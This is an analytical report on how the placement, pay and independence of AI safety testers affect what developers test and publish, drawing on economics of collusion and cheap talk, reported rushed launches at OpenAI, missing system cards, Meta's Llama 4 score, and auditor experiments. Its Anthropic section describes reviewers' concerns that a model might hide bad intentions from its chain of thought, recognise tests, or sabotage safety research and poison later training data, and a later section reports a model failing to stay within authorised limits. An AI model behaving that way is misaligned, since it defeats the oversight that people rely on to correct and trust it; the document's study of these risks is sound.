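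The basic model also assumes that the boss prefers the subordinate's favourite project to no project, which is doubtful when a release could do great harm. In a variation where one project is harmful and the boss can verify evidence, she withholds approval until the subordinate shows that his proposal isn't the harmful one. A developer can copy this by requiring evidence of safety before it approves a launch, instead of approving unless somebody objects. That should raise *a*, and it makes a missing report a reason to wait.

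### When the checker sides with the people it checks

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, considers three people: an owner, a worker who makes parts, and a supervisor who samples them and counts the faulty ones. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived. If she pays the supervisor the same wage whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, and she learns everything he knows for that wage.

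Tirole then lets the worker and the supervisor trade favours that the owner can't see or can't prove. The worker would earn more from a low count, so both gain by agreeing on one. In the extreme case, where the owner never learns anything else about quality, she wouldn't hire the supervisor because he would be useless to her.

Most of these favours are non-monetary, because money is easy to detect. Tirole's examples include workers who spare their foreman trouble on the shop floor, contractors who later hire the officials they dealt with, and affection and respect. A tester who works inside a research team could receive similar favours, such as early access to checkpoints, help when a test breaks, or a place on the next interesting project. Even without a corrupt deal, a tester who will soon need the same engineers' help again has a reason to report problems gently.

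Tirole expects collusion between a supervisor and a worker to be stronger the longer they work together. The worker can also tell whether the supervisor kept his side of the deal, because the worker, unlike the owner, knows what there was to find. This fits AI developers rather well, since a model's builders will usually know what the testers saw and the directors usually won't. Tirole suggests rotating supervisors or bringing in outsiders for short periods, though he notes that outside consultants often have limited access to information. He also warns that special units set up to police the police don't solve everything.

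The extreme case overstates the danger for AI. Customers, journalists and outside researchers find some faults after release, so a board can eventually compare its testers' reports with what happened. This comparison works for common faults, but it is much less useful for a rare catastrophe, which may not happen even if the testers were wrong about the risk, or for a model that is never released.

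Tirole also takes the supervisor's effort as given, so collusion can only lower r. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a second kind of collusion, in which the supervisor agrees beforehand to stop looking in return for a favour. This lowers d instead, and it is harder to detect afterwards because there is no finding to uncover. They show that the owner can safely ignore this second kind under some conditions.

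How much a team's position matters also depends on whether others can verify its evidence. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) presents a model in which the possibility of collusion costs the owner nothing extra if the supervisor reports "hard" information, which others can verify. Some test results are hard. A recording of a model breaking into a test server is convincing regardless of who made it. But "we tried for two weeks and found nothing" is soft, because a reader can count the attempts in the log but can't easily judge whether they were good ones. Most reports that clear a model for release rely partly on soft evidence, so a team's position should matter more for reassuring findings than for alarming ones.

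### What an adviser with different aims can get across

Even without favours, an adviser who wants something different from the decision-maker will have trouble telling her the truth in detail. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. The sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver can't check it, which economists call cheap talk. They found that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the fact lies in, and that messages carry more information when the two parties' preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in a proof supporting the first result, and the theorem still holds.

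An example with invented numbers shows why the tester's message has to be vague. Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. Leadership wants a level of precaution equal to the risk, but the tester would like to launch and wants precautions 10 points lower. If leadership believed exact numbers, a tester who found a risk of 60 would report 50. Leadership knows this, so it stops believing exact numbers.

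The tester can still credibly choose between two words. "Low" covers risks from 0 to 70 and "high" covers risks from 70 to 100, and leadership responds with precautions of 35 or 85, the middle of each range. At a risk of exactly 70, the tester wants precautions of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so she has no reason to distort her answer. If her preference differs from leadership's by only 2 points, five ranges are possible. If it differs by 25 points or more, nothing she says is informative. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explain that full honesty is possible when interests coincide and that communication conveys nothing useful when they are directly opposed.

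In this example, leadership isn't misled on average, because it discounts what it hears, but it can't tell a risk of 5 from a risk of 65. Information is also lost when a tester is more cautious than leadership. If she wants precautions 10 points higher, "high" has to cover everything from 30 to 100, and leadership partly discounts every alarm. This is one reason the fully outside team has a low a in the table. Moving testers out of the chain improves communication only if it brings their aims closer to the decision-maker's.

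This reasoning assumes that the receiver knows how biased the sender is, which may be true of executives who work with a testing team but isn't true of most readers of a system card. A reader who doesn't know to discount "low" is misled. It also assumes that the sender can say anything without penalty, which isn't always the case. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes another group of models, in which people can withhold evidence but not falsify it, and these are closer to a company with good logs. If a director knows that a test took place and that the team could show her the result, she can treat silence as bad news. If she doesn't know about the test, she can't infer anything from silence, so it is useful to record planned tests as well as results.

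Sobel and Crawford also assume that the sender already has the information. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) instead lets the sender decide what to learn before reporting, as a team does when it chooses its own tests. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that an expert's messages can become less informative when the decision-maker has some private information of her own. An executive who follows the AI model closely may be more ready to act on a clear warning but receive fewer of them.

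The theory is least settled on how much an adviser's bias affects the final decision. In Crawford and Sobel's setting, the receiver protects herself by discounting what the adviser says. Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, studied decisions with many possible actions and much uncertainty, and identified an equilibrium in which the outcome is exactly what the expert would have chosen with full authority. Choosing safeguards for a new AI model looks more like their setting than like Crawford and Sobel's, where the decision resembles picking a number from 0 to 100. If so, leadership may have little protection against a biased adviser, and whoever influences the testers' aims will also influence the decision.

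## Have launch dates and publicity changed what AI developers test and publish?

A launch date has shortened the time for safety testing at OpenAI at least once, as a member of its testing team has confirmed. There is also good evidence that developers have released models without the usual safety document, and that Meta advertised a score from a different version of its model. It is much harder to show that haste led a developer to release a dangerous model or publish a false safety finding. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous staff, and the companies dispute a lot of it.

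### Nine days for GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-4o in a live webcast on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI chose the date to draw attention away from Google, and that its safety teams had nine days to assess the model. One source described working days of more than 20 hours. The teams begged Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, over the objections of commercial staff, but this time she told them the date couldn't change. Murati also hosted the webcast, so the safety teams were asking the person who would present the product to delay it.

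The Washington Post had covered the same launch in a July 2024 article, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people told the Post that some safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests, and one of them complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. A representative of the Preparedness team gave the most useful account, because he was defending the company. He said the team did its evaluations in a single week, which was enough, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it".

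He also said that he and the company's leaders had agreed in April to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which his team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. The team rehearsed for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. The launch date was fixed, but with the fallback a bad result would have meant launching a somewhat weaker model, not cancelling the event. That makes it easier for a tester to report a bad result and for an executive to act on it. But the fallback only worked if somebody recognised the bad result in time, and the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the findings.

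OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether the team missed anything. A source told Kahn and colleagues that when GPT-4o launched, the team had not finished testing it, but its preliminary view was that the model was safe. The source said a safety researcher later found that the model seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion, its ability to change people's minds. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o "medium" on this measure, and its policy was not to release a model rated "high".

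OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests, and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely. It may well be right about the flaw, but to judge that, an outsider would need to know whether the company had checked the "medium" rating as thoroughly as the less welcome "high". The claim of safe use is weak evidence about this risk, because people whose opinions a chatbot has shifted are unlikely to notice, let alone complain.

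Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. A researcher who found the same result today would probably have no critical-risk threshold to compare it with.

Kahn and colleagues heard similar complaints about o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Their source said that Sam Altman wanted it out quickly to impress investors during a funding round, and that he overruled many of the teams under Murati. Some of the objections were about safety, but others were that the model performed too inconsistently to be a product, so the o1 dispute is weaker evidence about safety testing than the GPT-4o one. Two directors on the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, responded that the release demonstrated rigorous evaluation. Their support is some evidence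 of rigor, but it doesn't address the claim that leadership overruled staff.

In a deposition shown in court in May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered no when a lawyer asked whether she thought Altman had been telling the truth. Sworn testimony from a named executive is better evidence than an anonymous quotation, but this is still one side's account of a conversation, and it doesn't establish that the model skipped the review. The testimony came in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from its original structure. A jury rejected the lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict doesn't show whether the jurors believed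 Murati on this point.

### From months to days in 2025

After GPT-4o launched, OpenAI's spokesperson promised more time for testing. Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that the time had shrunk. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3.

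Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said it had saved time by automating tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, that it wasn't "very fair" to describe the testing as reduced.

OpenAI has a point about automation, since a script can run overnight what would take a team weeks. A drop from six months to a few days therefore doesn't mean that testers did a small fraction of the work. The complaints about what they tested are more informative than the number of days.

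One complaint was that staff tested earlier checkpoints instead of the version OpenAI released. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. A company could check this with fairly little work by rerunning a sample of the tests on the final version, and could publish any differences.

The other complaint was about fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a narrow subject. OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models fine-tuned for dangerous tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, to show what a determined person might get out of them. This testing requires special datasets and outside experts, so you would expect developers to skip it when time is short. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only on older and weaker models.

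Readers can partly check this without trusting an anonymous source. In its safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI mentioned that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task, but it gave no such result for its newer models. The company said in its defence that nobody requires fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly. OpenAI dropped its commitment to such testing in the new version of its Preparedness Framework, published within days of the Financial Times story. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

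A developer can also break a promise without deciding to. Another former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so divided up inside OpenAI that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". If this was common, some of the missing tests may have resulted from poor record-keeping as much as from a lack of resolve.

### What is known about testing time in 2026

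The figures for 2024 and 2025 are out of date, and there is little public evidence about current testing times. OpenAI's dates for GPT-6 Astra give a rough idea. The company released the model 27 days after it first warned publicly about Astra's hacking ability, and the GPT-4o teams had a third of that time. But engineers were also building safeguards during those 27 days, and the dates don't show how long testers had with the finished model.

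Astra also shows that a short test doesn't always favour the launch, and that a company's response to an unfinished test can matter as much as the test's length. After a few days of testing, OpenAI reached a cautious conclusion because it treated its uncertainty as a reason for stricter controls. Testers on GPT-4o had about as long, and their preliminary conclusion was that the model was safe to launch.

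The number of days spent testing before launch is also becoming less meaningful. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, published in November 2026, describes companies building internal evaluations for use throughout development, not only in a final assessment. A tester might now spend two months with checkpoints and two days with the final version. But good tests may be getting slower. The same article covers a paper in which Anthropic argued that single prompts and refusal rates can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Long conversations and tasks with many steps usually take longer to run and read.

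More time wouldn't fix a poor test, and a team may learn more from a good test run for a week than from a poor one run for six months. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make a test's results informative outside its specific settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

A fixed minimum period for safety testing would at least provide a public figure for its length. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (November 2026), annawang proposed that a developer file a hash of each checkpoint (a short fingerprint of its exact weights) with an auditor, then use the checkpoint only for safety testing for a set number of days. The period would start at 10 days, one more than OpenAI's safety teams reportedly had for GPT-4o, and might rise to 90. Managers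 could no longer shorten it to meet a launch date. The rule wouldn't require thorough testing during that time, but an auditor could check how many days had passed, which nobody outside OpenAI could do in 2024 or 2025.

### Late and missing system cards

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. Anyone could confirm this, whereas the disputes over testing time depend on leaks. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, OpenAI and other developers had committed to publishing safety results for their most advanced models. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so wouldn't get its own card.

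That explanation is possible, since GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's strongest model at every task. But the company had advertised it as a significant improvement on GPT-4o, its flagship multimodal model, in areas such as coding. OpenAI also decided for itself what counted as "frontier". Obsolete pointed out that OpenAI hadn't published a safety report promptly even for a product it did call a frontier model. It released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing the safety report that gave it that label.

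Google did something similar with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released in March 2025. In mid-April the model still had no safety report, though many people considered it the most capable in the world. Fortune reported that this broke promises Google had made to the White House and in Seoul. Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It published a short model card about three weeks after the release. Calling a release experimental doesn't reduce the risk to people already using it, so an exemption that might suit a small trial makes little sense for a model open to the public.

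There is no evidence in either case that someone found a danger and hid it. Outsiders can't tell whether a missing card reflects thorough testing that nobody had time to write up, hardly any testing, or a sincere belief that the model didn't need a card. To decide where to place these teams, it would help to know whether anyone who wanted a card published could have delayed the release until the card was ready, but neither company mentioned such a person in its explanation.

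Practice has since improved for at least some important models. OpenAI published Astra's card with the model in September 2026 and later corrected it publicly. Astra's launch is a fairer test of the company's current habits than GPT-4.1's, though one prominent launch under heavy scrutiny doesn't show how OpenAI handles minor models.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard score

When Meta released the Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a leaderboard score for a different version of its Maverick model from the one people could download. The leaderboard, LMArena, ranks models by having people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, which scored 1417 and placed second. Meta disclosed the difference in its announcement, though not prominently. When LMArena later ranked the public version, it came 32nd.

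LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate and more serious accusation, first made in an anonymous post, that the company had trained its models on test questions. He blamed the uneven quality that users reported on early problems at the services hosting the model. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

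LeCun's remark supports the complaint about mismatched versions but not the accusation about training on the test. He was senior enough to know, but he didn't run the group that built Llama 4, and he was leaving to start his own company when he gave the interview.

Every number in this case may be correct. The tests worked, but the documentation attached one model's result to another model's name, an error with an obvious commercial benefit. A reviewer with access to the files could have caught it by asking which version had earned each score. A junior member of the launch team could have caught it too, but would have had to tell colleagues to give up the second-place ranking.

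### Economic research under global affairs

Publicity matters even more for another kind of documentation, a company's research on its own social effects, because there may be no release rule that requires the company to publish it. Tom Cunningham, a member of OpenAI's economic research team, left the company in September 2025. A WIRED story, excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, cited four people who said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures.

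Cunningham's charge is often quoted in a stronger form than WIRED reported. According to WIRED's sources, his parting message described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* turned this into a claim that the team was already "pretty much functioning" as one. Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED, so the milder version is safer to rely on.

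OpenAI said that it had only widened the team's scope. In a message to staff, Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but that because it puts AI into the world, it should also "build the solutions" and not only raise problems. This is a reasonable view of what a company should do, but it's an awkward rule for a research team. If an economist finds that young people are losing jobs because of a product but has no remedy to propose, Kwon's principle seems to give her manager a reason to delay publishing.

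This case is the closest to the "public affairs" placement because of the team's reporting line. Gizmodo says the team's head, the economist Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who was known for political damage control. The economists previously belonged to the AGI Readiness team under Miles Brundage. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that they moved to Chatterji when Brundage resigned in October 2024.

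OpenAI's publication review was already restrictive before the economists began reporting to Lehane. Brundage was complaining about publication limits while they still worked for him. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he couldn't publish on everything that mattered to him. The new reporting line may have made the restrictions worse, or it may only have changed who told the economists about them.

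A position above management doesn't remove this pressure either. Meyer recalls that Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Her position allowed her to vote to remove Altman, which she later did.

The four sources' complaint is about which results the team chose to publish, and none of them is reported as saying that it falsified any. One published finding that Gizmodo mentions, that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, may be sound. Testing the complaint would require a list of the studies the team started, with the date and result of each, to compare with those it published. If unfavourable studies went unpublished more often than favourable ones, or took longer to appear, the sources would be right.

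### Anthropic publishes its critics

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might deliberately cause serious harm, together with two critical reviews, one by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and one by METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of such "sabotage" from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. It argued that the model was too unreliable to carry out long, complex plans, was bad at hiding its reasoning during them, and probably didn't have stable dangerous goals.

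The internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, accepted this conclusion. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, their team had all the information the authors had, checked the facts, redid some of the analysis and disagreed with some of the framing. Both reviews also questioned parts of the evidence and argument.

METR's objections are more detailed. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers agreed that the risk was low but listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. The significant ones were:

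- Opus 4 might hide bad intentions without ever writing them down in its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Anthropic had argued that it would find this very hard.
- The model might recognise a test without saying so, in which case its good behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests would be less reassuring than the report claimed.
- Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. If the company took few precautions, these might not be difficult at all.

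A reviewer with access can prompt a developer to recheck its claims, as one exchange during the review shows. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't pushed the model to make its chain of thought look innocent. If it had, a clean chain of thought would be weaker evidence of good intentions. Anthropic first replied that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

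Anthropic staff seem to have believed something convenient about their own training process until somebody asked them to prove it. There is no sign that a launch or concern about publicity caused that mistake. Mistakes like this are a reason to have a second team even in a company where nobody is pressuring the first.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that they weren't highly confident they had brought out Opus 4's full ability at sabotage. They also acknowledged that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, and said that Anthropic had moved away from this practice in newer models. They "largely agree" with the reviews but don't endorse every concern, and wrote that more time might have settled some of the disagreements.

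The published reviews also list fewer objections than the reviewers first raised. An earlier version of METR's review had six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the list shrank mostly because Anthropic fixed issues. Readers know this only because METR recorded the earlier totals in a footnote. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement that gave Anthropic the right to review its text before publication, and METR says Anthropic changed nothing.

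Anthropic deserves more credit than a company that keeps such reviews private, but publishing these was a fairly easy test of its candour. Both reviewers agreed with the main conclusion, so publication did the company little harm. The report was also a pilot, and no decision under Anthropic's safety policy depended on it. The company sent its draft for review on 20 August and finished on 26 October, by which time it had newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, that the report didn't cover. The reviewers had two months partly because no launch depended on their reviews. The test would be harder if a reviewer rejected the main conclusion a week before a release.

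Anthropic repeated the exercise in 2026 for Opus 4.6. METR received a draft of the internal team's review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a copy of the report that included five passages Anthropic removed from the public version (METR, 2026). METR's review found weaknesses in the reasoning in multiple places. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment results, which it had already listed as a significant issue in 2025. Publishing that objection evidently didn't resolve it, although it may be hard for anybody to resolve with current methods.

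### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. So an internal finding overrode a planned launch, although the company's safety teams couldn't get a few extra days in 2024.

The two decisions weren't equally hard. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than four weeks, so OpenAI had a leading product to sell while it worked on the new one. In May 2024 it had a launch date and an audience, and Google's conference was the next day. A delay is easier when the current model is new and no event depends on the next one, and the people who planned GPT-4o's fallback version seem to have understood this.

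By 2026, publicity had also become a reason for caution. After the attack on Hugging Face, another model that exceeded its limits would have been very damaging for OpenAI, and announcing a delay made the company look responsible. The decision may still have been sincere, but concern for reputation can make a company more likely to act on a tester's warning, particularly just after an accident. A team that depends on this support may lose some of it once people forget the accident.

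### Which cases become public

Evidence of pressure comes from leaks and evidence of restraint comes from company announcements, and both are selective. Staff who objected to a launch have more reason to call a reporter than staff who thought it went well, and companies can publicise a delayed model or a candid review without mentioning the objections they overruled. The cases above therefore show that developers sometimes face pressure over what they test and publish, and sometimes resist it, but they don't show how often either happens.

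The leaks are weak evidence of how often OpenAI rushed its launches. They concern at least three launches, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and David Robinson said he had overseen the safety reports for 12. It would be wrong to infer that a quarter of launches were rushed, because we don't know whether the others were unhurried or their testers kept quiet.

Comparing companies by their number of scandals is also unreliable. OpenAI has the most reported cases here, but it also gets a lot of press attention and has lost many safety staff who were then free to talk. Even so, the people who spoke to Kahn and colleagues asked for anonymity because they feared breaking nondisclosure terms in their employment or exit agreements. A company with stricter agreements, or with more loyal or more frightened staff, would have fewer leaks even if it rushed every test.

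A developer could directly measure how often launch dates cut testing short by logging how much time testers requested, how much they got and which planned tests they dropped. The log would have to cover every launch, not only those reported in the press.

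## Does it matter who hires, pays and promotes the checker?

Who hires and pays a checker can matter a great deal. In a field experiment in India, a new way of appointing and paying pollution auditors cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Laboratory experiments also suggest that people who work for one side tend to see the facts that side's way, even when nobody is lying. All of this evidence comes from outside AI, and the best of it concerns auditors who sell their services to clients, so it is more informative about appointment and pay than about reporting lines inside a company.

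### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules are strict on paper. The regulator recertifies auditors every two years, can decertify any who file false reports, and doesn't let a firm audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

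Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions, most of them textile plants, and chose about half at random for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
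- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool instead of from the factory.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

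The other factories kept the ordinary arrangement and paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent engineers to re-measure a sample of factories in both groups. Auditors under the ordinary arrangement had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, compared with about 5% under the reform.

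Most of the false readings were just under the limit, where a factory passes without its pollution looking suspiciously low. The table shows how many readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Arrangement | Auditors' readings | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Even under the reform, auditors reported far more narrow passes than the engineers found, so some false reporting continued.

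Part of the gap could have arisen even if the auditors were honest. Factories knew the audit dates in advance but not the re-check dates, so a factory could have run its filters on audit day and switched them off afterwards. But this doesn't explain why so many readings sat just below the limit, or why the gap shrank under the reform, where factories also knew when the auditor was coming.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements in the same year, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that reports of compliance were 18 percentage points less common at the factories in the reform group. The same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them and who would check their work, so the reform did more than attract honest auditors.

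Factories in the reform group then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of the average reduction is due to a few extremely high readings in the comparison group. Capping those readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

This pattern probably reflects the regulator's penalties, with owners cleaning up where they expected the regulator to act on an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

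### Which of the four changes worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the reform's parts, because every factory in the reform group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. Paying auditors from a central pool achieves little if a factory can still pick a lenient one, and random assignment doesn't help much if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. Without re-checks, an auditor could simply keep the extra money or share it with the factory.

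The evidence for two parts of the reform, accuracy pay and re-checks, is weaker. The pollution that auditors in the reform group reported fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group when accuracy pay began. That suggests the bonus had its own effect, but everyone in the reform group became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Under the ordinary arrangement, auditors reported more accurately after one of their clients had recently been re-checked, which tentatively suggests that re-checks matter too.

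Higher pay without checking seems less promising. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), who found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

This weakens Gujarat as an argument for moving AI evaluators. A company that only gave its testers a new manager and a separate budget would be copying roughly half of the reform, and the experiment doesn't show that this half would have worked on its own. A company could, however, adopt the re-checks without moving anybody.

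The results also cover only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people re-checking the audits might eventually collude with the auditors, a problem Tirole raised about units set up to police the police.

### Biased without lying

Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known that their numbers were false, but an AI tester who reports a model as safe usually believes it. The more relevant question is therefore whether working for one side distorts an honest person's judgement. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on this.

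The researchers first gave 139 professional auditors, all at one of the four largest accounting firms, five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. In one case, a sporting goods retailer had counted all its membership fees, including those for lifetime membership, as income for the current year. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for a potential investor. The company's auditors approved the accounts 29% of the time, and the investor's auditors 21%.

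The difference is modest, but a few words of instruction produced it, and no auditor had a real client or a fee to lose. The auditors also had reason to guard against bias, because the consent form stated that the study was about auditor independence and bias, and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. Their own valuations differed in the same direction as their approvals, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

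The second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a company and an adviser for each. All four read the same information. The advisers gave their clients advice on price, then wrote an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenters would see. They earned an extra $3 if this estimate came within $3 million of the value set by a panel of eight professors, which was $14 million. This gave the advisers a financial reason to be neutral, yet the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

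The advisers knew that their role had affected their estimates, but not by how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors'.

Moore and colleagues had expected money to increase the bias. They paid some advisers a flat fee, some according to the client's result, and some a small fee plus whatever "future business" the client chose to award. The method of payment made no significant difference to the private estimates. In the third experiment, with another 112 people, all advisers received a flat fee, but some never met their clients while others spent a few minutes chatting with them about hobbies and home towns. The two sides' advisers again disagreed, by about $5 million, but how well they knew their clients made no significant difference either.

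These two negative results are too weak to show that pay and friendship don't bias people's judgement. Each experiment had 56 advisers across six combinations of side and condition, or about nine people in each, and a study that small can easily miss a real effect. For example, advisers who had never met their clients leaned towards them by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the rest. The difference could be chance (p = 0.11), but if it is real, it is large. The payments were also only a few dollars.

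Another possible explanation is that the advisers wanted their private estimates to match what they had just said publicly. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility, but think working professionals would feel the same pressure more strongly. If so, a tester who helped write the case for releasing a model will find it hard to give the board a neutral opinion the next day.

The experiment with auditors gives little support to the idea that the company should ask for the neutral opinion first. Some auditors worked out their own figures before seeing the company's and others afterwards, and the order made no significant difference. All of them had been told whom they were working for before they started.

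*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes "moral seduction", in which professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If so, threats of punishment would do little, because people can't correct a bias they don't know they have.

This seems to conflict with the results from Gujarat, where auditors became much more truthful once they had a financial incentive to be. But the Gujarat reform also ended the auditors' dependence on their clients, whereas the advisers in the laboratory kept their clients throughout. The auditors could also take a proper reading if they wanted to be accurate, while the advisers had only a packet of documents about a company and couldn't have learned from it that their estimate was $4 million too low. Deliberate false reporting probably responds to incentives better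 than sincere misjudgement does.

### Two teams with the same employer

The closest parallel to an AI developer's choice comes from a single credit-rating agency. Griffin and Tang (2011), as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared how two of its teams judged collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of loans. The agency's internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the difference in accuracy predicted which securities the agency would later downgrade.

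Both teams worked for the same company and depended on its success, yet their judgements evidently weren't equally biased. That is encouraging for a developer that wants a more independent team without going outside the company. But the agency didn't assign its staff to the two teams at random, so the comparison can't show whether the surveillance team was more accurate because of its distance from the business or because it had different people or better methods.

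Who checkers feel accountable to may also matter. According to Moore and colleagues, an experiment by Buchman, Tetlock and Reed (1996) found that auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than auditors who felt accountable to others in their own firm. Similarly, if an AI tester still thinks about the launch manager's reaction as she writes, a reporting line to somebody else may not change much.

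### Risk officers at American banks

Researchers should be able to use company data to test whether strong risk teams make a difference outside the laboratory. But cautious companies tend to have strong risk teams, so it is hard to separate the team's effect from the company's caution.

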